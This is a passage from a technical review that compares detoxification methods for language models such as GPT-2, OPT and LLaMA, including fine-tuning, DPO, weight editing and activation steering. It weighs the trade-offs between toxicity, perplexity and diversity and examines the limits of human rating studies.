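In fine-tuning, the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, so it also affects the strength of detoxification. In *UNIDETOX*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on 640 synthetic texts designed to counteract toxicity, at a rate of either 0.00001 or 0.00005. They chose the number of steps separately for each rate, 5,000 for the lower and 3,000 for the higher, so the comparison changes two settings. The rate multiplied by the number of steps, a rough measure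 of how far the weights move in total, is three times as large at the higher rate.

The test prompts were statements about social groups. For GPT-2 XL, expected maximum toxicity on the Perspective scale fell from 0.48 to 0.42 at the lower rate and 0.37 at the higher one. Dist-2 fell from 0.43 to 0.38 and then 0.37. Nearly all of the loss of diversity therefore occurred at the lower rate, while toxicity continued to fall at the higher one. This study must compute Dist-2 on a different scale from Quark's, because its untreated model scores 0.43, a value that marked a collapse in diversity in Quark.

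Larger models reacted differently. The next table gives the values for the untreated model, the lower rate and the higher rate, in that order, with toxicity scored by Detoxify:

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Output perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.76 → 0.55 → 0.31 | 17.30 → 16.57 → 10.62 | 0.41 → 0.38 → 0.27 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.43 → 0.35 | 10.69 → 31.61 → 7.85 | 0.43 → 0.33 → 0.23 |
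| LLaMA2-7B | 0.57 → 0.54 → 0.32 | 8.56 → 9.04 → 7.70 | 0.42 → 0.39 → 0.24 |

At the higher rate, all three models have lower perplexity than before detoxification, but each has lost between a third and a half of its Dist-2. Anyone who looked only at toxicity and perplexity would conclude that stronger training had improved the models.

In the published samples, the more strongly trained GPT-2 XL began all five of its continuations of a statement about bisexuality with "That is" or "This is", and most of them went on to mention a study, a debate or a political proposal. Two of the five continuations from OPT-6.7B match GPT-2 XL's word for word. Either both models learned the same phrases from the synthetic texts, or someone copied the lines into the wrong list.

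### Comparing curves instead of rows

These sweeps show why one row of results per method is not enough to rank two methods. With $\beta = 50$, RAD has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.183 whether it uses 20 or 50 candidate words, but its perplexity is 13.06 with 20 and 17.62 with 50. PPO's perplexity is 14.27, so whether RAD looks more fluent than PPO depends on the number of candidate words, even though RAD's toxicity is the same at both settings.

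Comparing single rows of a results table, even well-chosen ones, often doesn't show which method is better. Quark has a toxicity of 0.196 and a perplexity of 12.47, while RAD at its usual setting ($\beta = 50$) has 0.148 and 13.70, so RAD is less toxic but Quark is more fluent. Results for RAD at several values of $\beta$ form a curve, which can be used to estimate RAD's perplexity at Quark's level of toxicity. A straight line between RAD's results for $\beta = 30$ (0.211 and 12.69) and $\beta = 50$ gives about 12.9, which is 3% higher than Quark's perplexity. At PPO's toxicity of 0.218, the same method gives RAD a perplexity of about 12.6, which is 11% lower than PPO's.

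This ranking is provisional because the toxicity scores for Quark and PPO come from 2022 and those for RAD from 2023. Deng and Raffel kept the old scores because Quark and PPO were trained against the older version of Perspective. Perspective's scores for GPT-2 have fallen since 2021, so new scores would probably favour Quark and PPO.

A fair comparison also has to hold losses in both fluency and diversity constant. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues tuned the rival methods separately for each model, looking for the lowest toxicity at a perplexity no more than 10% above UniDetox's highest. For DExperts without its non-toxic expert, they tried strengths from 0.1 to 2.0, but on GPT-2 XL the limit forced them to use the weakest, 0.1. At that strength, DExperts lowered expected maximum toxicity only from 0.48 to 0.46, while UniDetox at its stronger setting lowered it to 0.37. But DExperts kept more diversity,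 with a Dist-2 of 0.44 against UniDetox's 0.37. A limit on lost diversity instead of perplexity could have allowed a much stronger setting for DExperts and might have ruled out UniDetox's stronger setting.

Their search also showed that the same strength affects models differently, so running two models at the same strength isn't an equal comparison. At a strength of 1.8, this version of DExperts raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 69.27 but OPT-6.7B's only to 25.92. Task arithmetic, which subtracts the weight changes that toxic training causes, led to a perplexity of 25.81 in OPT-6.7B and 275.51 in Falcon-7B at a strength of 0.14.

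Saglam and Kalogerias compare methods by looking for lower toxicity at a similar perplexity, or the reverse. In their low-temperature test on the "challenging" prompts, they ran RAD at six strengths with GPT-2 Large:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| RAD, β = 10 | 0.419 | 4.39 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 75 | 0.159 | 6.25 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 7.21 |
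| RAD, β = 300 | 0.070 | 19.46 |
| RAD, β = 500 | 0.062 | 35.79 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 5.53 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 7.46 |

TIDE, which adjusts the prompt's embeddings, does better than RAD. On this curve, RAD's toxicity is 0.05 higher than TIDE's at the same perplexity, and its perplexity is about 13% higher at the same toxicity. GeDi is clearly worse than RAD, which at $\beta = 100$ has less than half of GeDi's toxicity and a slightly lower perplexity. TIDE's lead over RAD depends on the model. On Llama 3.1-8B, TIDE's toxicity was 0.184 and RAD's was 0.194 at almost the same perplexity.

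Trade-off curves can be compared this way only where they overlap. At the ordinary temperature of 1, TIDE reached a toxicity of 0.324 with a perplexity of 13.98. Saglam and Kalogerias ran RAD at that temperature only up to $\beta = 100$, where its toxicity was 0.366 and its perplexity 12.22. TIDE was less toxic but also less fluent, so we can't tell which method has the better trade-off without results for RAD at a stronger setting.

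TIDE appears as a single point in these comparisons, although it was tested with a setting that trades toxicity against fluency. The setting limits how far the embeddings may move from the original prompt. Saglam and Kalogerias found that a tighter limit generally made the text more fluent and more toxic, yet they state that TIDE needs no setting to balance toxicity against perplexity and that it operates close to the best trade-off possible for methods that adjust embeddings. They tried six limits, which is enough to draw a curve for TIDE and check whether it stays ahead of RAD at other levels of toxicity.

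## Experiments on training data and on the model's internals

Much of GPT-2's loss of fluency in detoxification comes from changes to harmless words, so an intervention aimed more precisely at the source of toxicity might preserve more fluency. Researchers have looked for that source in the training data and in the model's activations as it generates text.

### Training text distilled from GPT-2 XL

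To make the 640 synthetic texts that UniDetox trains on, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues first trained a copy of GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech. They then generated new text token by token, with probabilities proportional to

$$\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{toxic}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

This is the same ratio that steers the anti-expert-only version of DExperts. To keep the text readable, generation was limited to tokens at least a tenth as probable as the base model's top choice. The texts contain at most 164,000 tokens in total, compared with the 63 million that DAPT used on GPT-2 Large.

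Write $\theta$ for the weights of the base model and $\tau$ for the change in weights that the hate-speech training caused. To a first approximation,

$$\log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{toxic}}(x) \approx -\tau \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x).$$

Training on a text $x$ moves the weights along the gradient on the right, so a text with a high score on the left moves them away from the toxic copy.

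A control experiment suggests that this contrast matters less than the theory implies. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on ordinary samples of its own text. They tested on statements about people with disabilities, a topic they had left out of the hate-speech examples. The toxicity probability, scored by Detoxify, was 0.41 for the base model, 0.35 after training on ordinary samples and 0.33 after UniDetox at its lower learning rate. Training on ordinary samples therefore achieved three quarters of the improvement without any contrast, perhaps because GPT-2's unprompted writing is mostly neutral prose. It also produced most of the loss in diversity, with Dist-2 falling from 0.43 to 0.39, compared with 0.38 under UniDetox. Output perplexity improved under UniDetox, from 17.28 to 15.23. At the higher learning rate the toxicity probability fell to 0.25, but the control has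 only one setting, so it is unknown how much the contrast contributed there.

The distilled texts also carry over traits other than politeness, such as political leaning. A classifier labelled 51% of GPT-2 XL's ordinary samples as left-leaning and 23% as right-leaning, compared with 45% and 30% of the distilled texts. General knowledge suffered in larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, LLaMA2-7B dropped from 41.7% to 36.3% at the higher rate, while GPT-2 XL, which started closer to the guessing score, dropped from 32.1% to 31.4%. On the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, the lower rate raised the toxicity probability from 0.39 to 0.44 for the groups that the hate-speech examples covered.

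### Adding toxic text to pretraining

Developers often filter toxic pages out of pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text instead. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web text, plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the total, depending on the version.

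Their reasoning starts from the fact that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share directions. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, and pushing against it will disturb them too. They measure the overlap of concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. In a toy transformer with 12 features and four dimensions, at least one feature must have an overlap of 0.43 or more, and the average was about 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data overlapped more than the rest, and the difference shrank as their share of the data grew.

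Li, Chen and colleagues used inference-time intervention to detoxify the Olmo models. This method shifts the output of selected attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens, away from a toxic direction. They tested it on RealToxicityPrompts and on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the perplexities are converted from their reported losses on web text.

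| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Fixed-text perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| Clean | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| Clean | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 15.2 |
| Clean | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
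| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With steering, it was less toxic at every strength. Its advantage at equal perplexity was large on ToxiGen but uneven on RealToxicityPrompts. On RealToxicityPrompts, weak steering made it about as toxic as the clean model with medium steering, at a lower perplexity, but its result with medium steering was about the same as the clean model's with strong steering. Li, Chen and colleagues trained their toxicity classifiers for the attention heads on ToxiGen, which may help explain the difference between the two benchmarks.

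Their results with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, are more striking. DPO lowered the clean model's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts only from 31.2 to 29.7, but it lowered the 10% model's from 46.1 to 13.0. The final perplexities were nearly equal, at 15.0 and 15.3.

Adding moderate amounts of 4chan text slightly improved MMLU scores before steering. Later detoxification worked best with about 10% toxic data, and above that share the steered models became more toxic again. Because all the added text came from 4chan, the benefit could come partly from exposure to informal forum writing in general, which C4 may also lack.

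### How DPO works

Under a KL penalty, the best model $p^*$ satisfies $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta \ln Z$, where $r$ is the reward and $p_0$ the base model. For two continuations of the same prompt, the term $\beta \ln Z$ is identical and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO exploits this by treating the model's own log ratio as the reward, so it needs neither PPO's value model nor a classifier during training. For a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, it minimises

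$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y_+)}{p_0(y_+)} - \beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y_-)}{p_0(y_-)}\right), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the clean continuation and cuts that of the toxic one to a tenth of its initial value, the loss falls to about 0.55.

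Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium. They built 24,576 preference pairs, using sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as prompts. In each pair, the preferred answer was GPT-2's most probable continuation, and the rejected one was generated using PPLM to make the text more toxic. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On the "challenging" prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, the average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 21.7 to 23.34.

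### Where the toxicity goes

GPT-2 Medium passes a vector of 1,024 numbers through 24 layers, each of which adds something to it. Part of each layer is a bank of 4,096 neurons. Neuron $i$ compares the incoming vector $x$ with its "key" $k_i$ and adds its "value" $v_i$, scaled by the strength of the match:

$$m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \text{GeLU}(x \cdot k_i),$$

where GeLU is a function that stays close to zero for poor matches. The final vector determines the logits, so each value vector makes some words more likely and others less.

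To find the neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the last layer's vectors whether a text is toxic, with 94% accuracy. The probe's weights define a toxic direction, and the researchers picked the 128 value vectors closest to it. These vectors promote recognisably abusive words. One promotes sexual terms, and another promotes words such as "idiots", "stupid" and "smug". Subtracting just one of these vectors from the last layer lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305.

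DPO barely changed these vectors. Every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. But the toxic neurons fired less strongly. Tiny shifts in many earlier neurons add up to an offset that moves the vector $x$ away from the toxic keys, so the toxic values contribute less. Lee and colleagues then reversed the effect by multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten, which raised toxicity to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO.

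After this reversal, the model was as toxic as before DPO, but its perplexity stayed at 23.30 instead of returning to 21.7. The 8% rise therefore comes from the offset, which also affects ordinary Wikipedia prose, and not from writing less toxic text. The rise may be larger for other kinds of writing, because the training prompts came from the same collection as the test text and the preferred answers were GPT-2's own.

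### A revised account

Suppressing a few toxic neurons explains only a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, fixed the 256 most toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium, before DPO training, at the average activations they have after it. DPO lowered the model's Detoxify toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.210. The patch alone lowered it to 0.465, achieving 24% of DPO's reduction. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the share was between 2% and 17%.

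This is compatible with the reversal experiment, because amplifying seven neurons can be enough to make a model toxic even if silencing them isn't enough to remove the toxicity. Yang and colleagues also confirmed that DPO barely alters the value vectors, which is consistent with the idea of a bypass. But the bypass involves far more neurons than the earlier account suggested. Some neurons that point away from toxicity fire more after DPO, and some that point towards it fire less. Just over half of all neurons contribute less to the toxic direction after DPO, and the rest contribute more.

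When Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons whose toxic contribution falls under DPO, GPT-2 Medium's toxicity dropped to 0.139, well below DPO's result. Its log perplexity on WikiText-2 stayed at the base model's 3.08, compared with 3.15 after DPO. They also had the models continue 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and used F1 to measure word overlap with the real continuations. F1 fell from 0.193 to 0.170 with the patch but did not fall with DPO. Their practical method, which shifts activations without needing a DPO-trained model, reduced toxicity to 0.203 and left perplexity unchanged, but lowered F1 to 0.183.

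A likely reason for the disagreement is that a perplexity test gives the model human-written text before every prediction. During generation the model builds on its own output, so small errors can accumulate.

### Removing toxic directions

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, edit the weights directly. Their method, ProFS (also known as DETOX), works on pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences:

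1. At each of the chosen layers, the program computes a vector for every sentence and subtracts the non-toxic vector from its toxic partner.
2. It removes the part of each difference that lies along the average non-toxic vector, which mostly represents commas, "the" and other frequent tokens.
3. Singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for most of what remains.
4. The program deletes these directions from the value weights: $W_{\text{new}} = (I - P)\,W$, where $P$ projects onto the toxic directions.

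If the toxic direction were the first axis of a plane, the edit would turn a value vector of (3, 4) into (0, 4). Uppaal and colleagues argue that this resembles a single DPO step with the noise removed, because DPO's gradient also depends on differences between toxic and non-toxic vectors. The edit doesn't perfectly separate toxic language from other language. In GPT-2, the strongest direction corresponds to obscenities, but the second mixes them with "really", "kinda" and "damn", so deleting it may also suppress casual speech.

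Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, tested ProFS on GPT-2 Medium. Average toxicity on the challenging prompts fell from 54.3% to 24.5%, while WikiText perplexity rose 11%, from 30.01 to 33.46.

Their own method, subspace intervention, leaves the weights alone and removes toxic directions from the last hidden vector $h$ at each step, using $h - \beta P h$. They find the directions from the gradient of the log probability of toxic tokens. For a model whose logits are $W h$, that gradient is

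$$\nabla_h \log P(y) = W_y - \sum_v P(v)\,W_v,$$

the output vector of the toxic word minus an average over all words. The method therefore comes close to a soft word list, which lowers the probability of known toxic words and of others with similar output vectors.

It had almost no effect on GPT-2 Medium, where toxicity went from 54.25% to 53.93% and perplexity from 30.01 to 30.16. On Mistral-7B, it reduced toxicity from 50.4% to 31.4% but raised perplexity from 7.71 to 9.19. Singh and colleagues suggest that small models lack rich enough representations for this kind of control. EigenShift, another editing method in their comparison, also failed on GPT-2 Medium. But ProFS more than halved toxicity in the same model, so model size can't be the whole explanation.

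### Steering attention heads

DeStein works on attention heads in GPT-2. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DeStein*, had GPT-2 Large write 10,000 texts without a prompt, kept the 500 most toxic and asked GPT-4 to rephrase each one politely. For every attention head, they averaged the difference in activation between polite and toxic versions to get a vector $z$. During generation the head's output $h$ becomes

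$$\hat h = h + \alpha_{\text{probe}}\,\alpha\, z,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength and $\alpha_{\text{probe}}$ is the accuracy with which a linear probe can detect toxicity in that head. A head with a 90% accurate probe thus gets a push 1.5 times as strong as one at 60%.

In a test of GPT-2 Large on 10,000 prompts, half of them toxic, the method reduced expected maximum toxicity from 0.557 to 0.203 and toxicity probability from 0.567 to 0.061. Output perplexity rose from 27.25 to 37.81, while Dist-2 barely changed. On GPT-2 XL, expected maximum toxicity fell less, from 0.560 to 0.322, but perplexity rose by almost the same proportion, from 18.14 to 24.99. Generation took 14% longer than with plain GPT-2 Large.

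Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, look for attention heads that cause toxicity rather than merely reflect it. They rank heads by an estimate of the probability that the output would be toxic with a given feature and non-toxic without it, and steer only the top ones. They tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, not GPT-2. In LLaMA-3-8B, steering 36 heads lowered the average Detoxify score on one dataset from 0.475 to 0.364, while perplexity under the base model rose only from 13.00 to 13.44. Choosing heads by probe accuracy gave about the same toxicity, 0.379, but raised perplexity to 14.95.

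The loss of fluency stays small only when the reduction in toxicity is modest. With 72 heads and twice the strength, toxicity in LLaMA-3-8B fell to 0.011, but perplexity reached 29.88 and a fluency rating by GPT-4o-mini dropped from 1.47 to 0.45. Mistral-7B's fluency worsened more abruptly. With 18 heads, raising the strength from 2 to 5 cut toxicity from 0.289 to 0.046 but raised perplexity from 9.47 to 71.76.

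### An edit that switches itself off

*DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025) has the smallest reported loss in text quality. It replaces the single toxic direction with five, one each for insults, identity-based hate, obscenity, threats and other toxic text. At each step, the method picks the direction most similar to the current hidden state of GPT-2 Large and subtracts it from the last layer. If even the highest similarity is negative, it changes nothing.

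Average toxicity on the challenging prompts fell from 0.415 to 0.089, while WikiText-2 perplexity rose from 18.77 to 18.78 and Dist-1 fell from 0.828 to 0.804. Using five separate directions instead of one helps most with rarer kinds of abuse. For threats, the base model scored 0.534, compared with 0.313 with a single direction and 0.148 with five.

Perplexity stayed flat mostly because the edit is seldom active on Wikipedia text. When Cho and colleagues applied the edit at every step, perplexity rose to 21.90. When they left out the direction for "other" toxic text, perplexity matched the base model's to four decimal places, which suggests that the remaining four directions were never active. Leaving encyclopedic prose mostly unchanged is an advantage, but the test provides little evidence of how well GPT-2 writes while the edit is on. It also can't detect side effects on other subjects.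 The words closest to the direction for identity-based hate include "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT", so subtracting it makes the model less likely to mention these groups at all.

### A smaller cost or a different measure

The results on GPT-2 differ in what the perplexity was measured on:

| Method | Model | Toxicity | Text used for perplexity | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | GPT-2 Medium | 0.453 → 0.208 | Wikipedia | +8% |
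| Subtracting the probe direction | GPT-2 Medium | 0.453 → 0.245 | Wikipedia | +9% |
| ProFS | GPT-2 Medium | 0.543 → 0.245 | Wikipedia | +11% |
| DAPI | GPT-2 Large | 0.415 → 0.089 | Wikipedia | +0.1% |
| DeStein | GPT-2 Large | 0.557 → 0.203 | own continuations | +39% |
| DeStein | GPT-2 XL | 0.560 → 0.322 | own continuations | +38% |
| UniDetox, lower rate | GPT-2 XL | 0.54 → 0.46 | own continuations | −12% |

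Toxicity is an average score in the first four rows and expected maximum toxicity in the others. The classifiers also differ, so only the rough size of each reduction is comparable.

On GPT-2 Medium, roughly halving toxicity raises perplexity on Wikipedia by about the same amount whether researchers retrain the model, edit its weights or subtract a direction from its activations as it generates text, so targeting the internals has no clear advantage on this model. A perfect method would make all harmless text slightly more probable, which would lower perplexity on clean articles. Any rise on Wikipedia therefore reflects damage to harmless language, and understates it because perplexity should have fallen.

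Detoxification sometimes raises Wikipedia perplexity more than output perplexity. Cho and colleagues found that DExperts tripled Wikipedia perplexity on GPT-2 Large, from 18.77 to 58.18, although Liu and colleagues had reported a rise of only 27% in output perplexity. DExperts discards improbable words before it generates text, so some of its distortions may show up only on fixed text. The implementation may matter as much, since Li, Jiang and colleagues reran DExperts and got an output perplexity of 74.45, against 27.25 for the base model. Separating these explanations would require measuring both kinds of perplexity on the same detoxified model, and the main results of these studies give only one.

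## What human raters found

Output perplexity and fixed-text perplexity can give conflicting results for the same method, and a language model computes both, so some research groups have also asked people to rate the continuations. These raters mostly confirm that detoxification lowers toxicity, and they notice less damage to fluency than perplexity suggests. However, the studies are small, and raters who see one short text at a time can't judge everything detoxification might change.

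### DExperts

Liu and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare DExperts with each of GPT-2 Large, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi on 120 non-toxic prompts. Each model wrote two continuations per prompt, which gave 960 pairs. Three raters read each pair and chose which continuation was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more topical, meaning that it followed more naturally and logically from the prompt. They could also rate the two as equal.

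Raters chose DExperts as less toxic than GPT-2 more often than they chose the reverse, by ten percentage points, and rated the two equally fluent. Yet DExperts' output perplexity was 27% higher than GPT-2's. Either people don't notice a rise of that size in a 20-token continuation, or the rise comes from a few garbled continuations that the raters seldom saw.

Human raters gave DExperts a larger lead on toxicity than Perspective's scores suggest. If all prompts were equally risky, those scores would predict a lead of only about 2.4 points. The true gap is probably larger because prompts differ in risk, but the raters probably also reacted to mild rudeness that Perspective scores below 0.5.

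### Quark's wins and ties

Lu and colleagues asked the same three questions about Quark. They used 100 random prompts per dataset, from RealToxicityPrompts and WritingPrompts, and compared Quark with six other models, again with two continuations per model and three raters per pair. That makes 200 pairs per rival and dataset, or 100 if their reported total of 1,200 covers both datasets. On RealToxicityPrompts, the first number in each cell is the share of pairs in which Quark won, and the second is the share in which its rival won:

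| Quark against | Less toxic | More topical | More fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 21% to 7% | 22% to 14% | 26% to 19% |
| PPLM | 20% to 8% | 23% to 14% | 27% to 17% |
| GeDi | 15% to 6% | 21% to 13% | 29% to 15% |
| DExperts | 14% to 10% | 18% to 18% | 26% to 21% |
| DAPT | 12% to 12% | 20% to 16% | 23% to 18% |
| PPO | 12% to 12% | 22% to 14% | 28% to 18% |

Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic, more topical and more fluent than all the baselines on both datasets, but their results include four ties. On RealToxicityPrompts, Quark tied with DAPT and PPO on toxicity and with DExperts on topicality. On WritingPrompts, it tied with plain GPT-2 on topicality, at 20% each.

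The tie with DAPT doesn't show that DAPT is as clean as Quark, because a test of this size can easily miss the difference between them. DAPT's toxicity probability is 0.360 and Quark's is 0.035. If all prompts were equally risky, 1.8% of DAPT's single continuations and 0.14% of Quark's would be toxic, so only three or four of 200 pairs would include a toxic continuation from DAPT. The ratings can therefore add little to Perspective's ranking of methods that are rarely toxic.

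Quark's lead over GPT-2 on fluency is also uncertain. If each of the 200 pairs counts once, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.26 + 0.19 - (0.26 - 0.19)^2}{200}} \approx 0.047,$$

so a lead of 0.07 is only about 1.5 standard errors. The lead on toxicity, 0.14, is almost four. Quark did win on fluency against all six rivals on both datasets, which is harder to attribute to chance. Part of the reason may be that its continuations are blander, since a plain sentence is easy to read and no question asked whether the text was dull.

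The fluency ratings agree with perplexity only in the most extreme case. GeDi had by far the highest output perplexity and lost to Quark by the widest margin (41% to 14% on story prompts). PPO and DExperts each raised perplexity by about a quarter over their base model, but on RealToxicityPrompts PPO lost to Quark by ten points and DExperts by five.

### A larger rating study

Pairwise choices show which of two texts people prefer, but not whether either one is toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, had raters judge each continuation separately. Their model was not GPT-2 but a Transformer-XL with 1.4 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2 XL, which they trained on C4. They reduced its toxicity in three ways:

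- **Training-data filtering.** They trained new models from scratch after removing every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These thresholds left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.
- **Output filtering.** The program generated up to four continuations and stopped at the first that a separate BERT classifier scored below 0.01. If none did, it returned the one with the lowest score.
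- **PPLM.** A classifier steered the model's hidden states during generation.

They first ran the usual automatic test on RealToxicityPrompts:

| Setting | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Data filtered at 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Data filtered at 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
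| Data filtered at 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| PPLM | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Output filtering | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Data filtered at 0.05, output filtering | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| All three methods | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Output filtering reduced toxicity more than discarding 78% of the training documents. Combining the two left so little measured toxicity that Welbl and colleagues doubted whether further reductions would be meaningful, so they used human raters to check.

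Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 continuations for each setting, a quarter of them from toxic prompts. The continuations were up to 100 tokens long and ended with a complete sentence, because the researchers had found that 20 tokens can be too few to judge and that cutting a word in the middle can leave a fragment such as "ass", which triggers the classifier. High-scoring texts were rare, so the researchers included more of them than a random sample would contain and weighted the ratings to correct for this.

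At least three people from a pool of 49 paid contractors rated each continuation as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or "not sure". They judged only what the continuation added, but in the context of the prompt. For example, after "Poor people don't deserve to live in", "nice houses" is toxic and "squalor" is non-toxic under the instructions. Welbl and colleagues dropped the "not sure" ratings, scored both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and averaged the scores.

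They measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same text and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.49 for the standard model, so raters disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. The instructions left many cases open, such as sarcasm, neutral reports of crimes, quoted insults and rudeness towards Nazis.

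Average human toxicity ratings fell along with average Perspective scores, and the methods ranked in much the same order on both. The toxicity reductions measured with Perspective are therefore real on average, although raters often disagreed about individual texts.

### More false alarms after detoxification

Perspective's highest scores became much less reliable after detoxification. Welbl and colleagues found that, after strong detoxification, raters judged most continuations scoring above 0.75 to be harmless. This tendency grew with stronger filtering and with combinations of methods, although the combination of all three methods had only three samples in the top score band.

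This can happen even if detoxification works well. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 0.5% of harmless ones. If 30 of 1,000 continuations are toxic, it flags 24 of them and about five harmless ones, so 17% of its flags are false alarms. If detoxification leaves only three toxic continuations, the classifier flags two or three of them and still flags about five harmless ones, so two thirds of its flags are false alarms. At that point, lowering the score further will mostly remove harmless text.

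Saglam and Kalogerias justify TIDE's stopping threshold of 0.5 by noting that it matches human raters' judgments 88% of the time. But that figure comes from human-written documents, and agreement is probably much lower on high-scoring text from a strongly detoxified model.

The rank correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores was 0.49 for the standard model, 0.30 for the model trained on data filtered at 0.05, and 0.17 when that model also had output filtering. Adding PPLM brought the correlation back to 0.49, so the decline varies by method. The BERT classifier agreed with the raters better than Perspective did in seven of the eight settings that Welbl and colleagues compared.

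Many of the false alarms involve words for social groups. Of the standard model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. For the model with data filtered at 0.05, 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations contained the word. One of the researchers inspected 50 such continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear.

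The share can rise without the filtered model writing about gay people more often. The model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.17, which means that flagged continuations became about a third as common if all prompts were equally risky. If flagged mentions of a group stayed as frequent as before, their share would triple. The share for "Muslim" did triple, from 3.9% to 11.7%, but the share for "gay" rose sevenfold, and Welbl and colleagues don't explain the difference.

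### Little visible loss of quality

The same raters answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" when asked whether each continuation was grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt in style and topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard model scored 0.98 for grammar and 0.98 for comprehensibility, and no method lowered either score by more than 0.01. Consistency ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the standard model.

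The largest change, 0.04, was an improvement in consistency under PPLM. In their text, Welbl and colleagues wrongly describe it as a change in grammar. The PPLM scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers removed highly repetitive samples before the raters saw them.

These ratings are hard to reconcile with the model's performance on text written by people. After filtering at 0.05, its loss on web text was about as high as that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Perhaps the filtered model became worse at predicting kinds of text it no longer writes, which raters would never see. Or the three-point scale may be too coarse to show the difference. Ratings of the smaller model's output could have distinguished between these explanations, but Welbl and colleagues don't report any.

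### What short ratings miss

None of these studies tested variety. In the DExperts and Quark studies, raters compared one continuation from each model at a time. If a model gave the same sensible continuation every time it received the same prompt, raters would still see fluent, relevant text. Raters also can't notice that a word like "woman" has become four times rarer, because any single sentence without it looks normal. To test for such losses, researchers could show raters all 25 continuations of a prompt from each model and ask which set is more varied.

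A 20-token continuation often stops before the sentence is complete, so it gives little evidence of whether a model can stay on topic or develop an argument. Toxicity is also harder to judge in short texts. For toxic prompts, Welbl and colleagues found a low correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores when continuations had fewer than 50 words.

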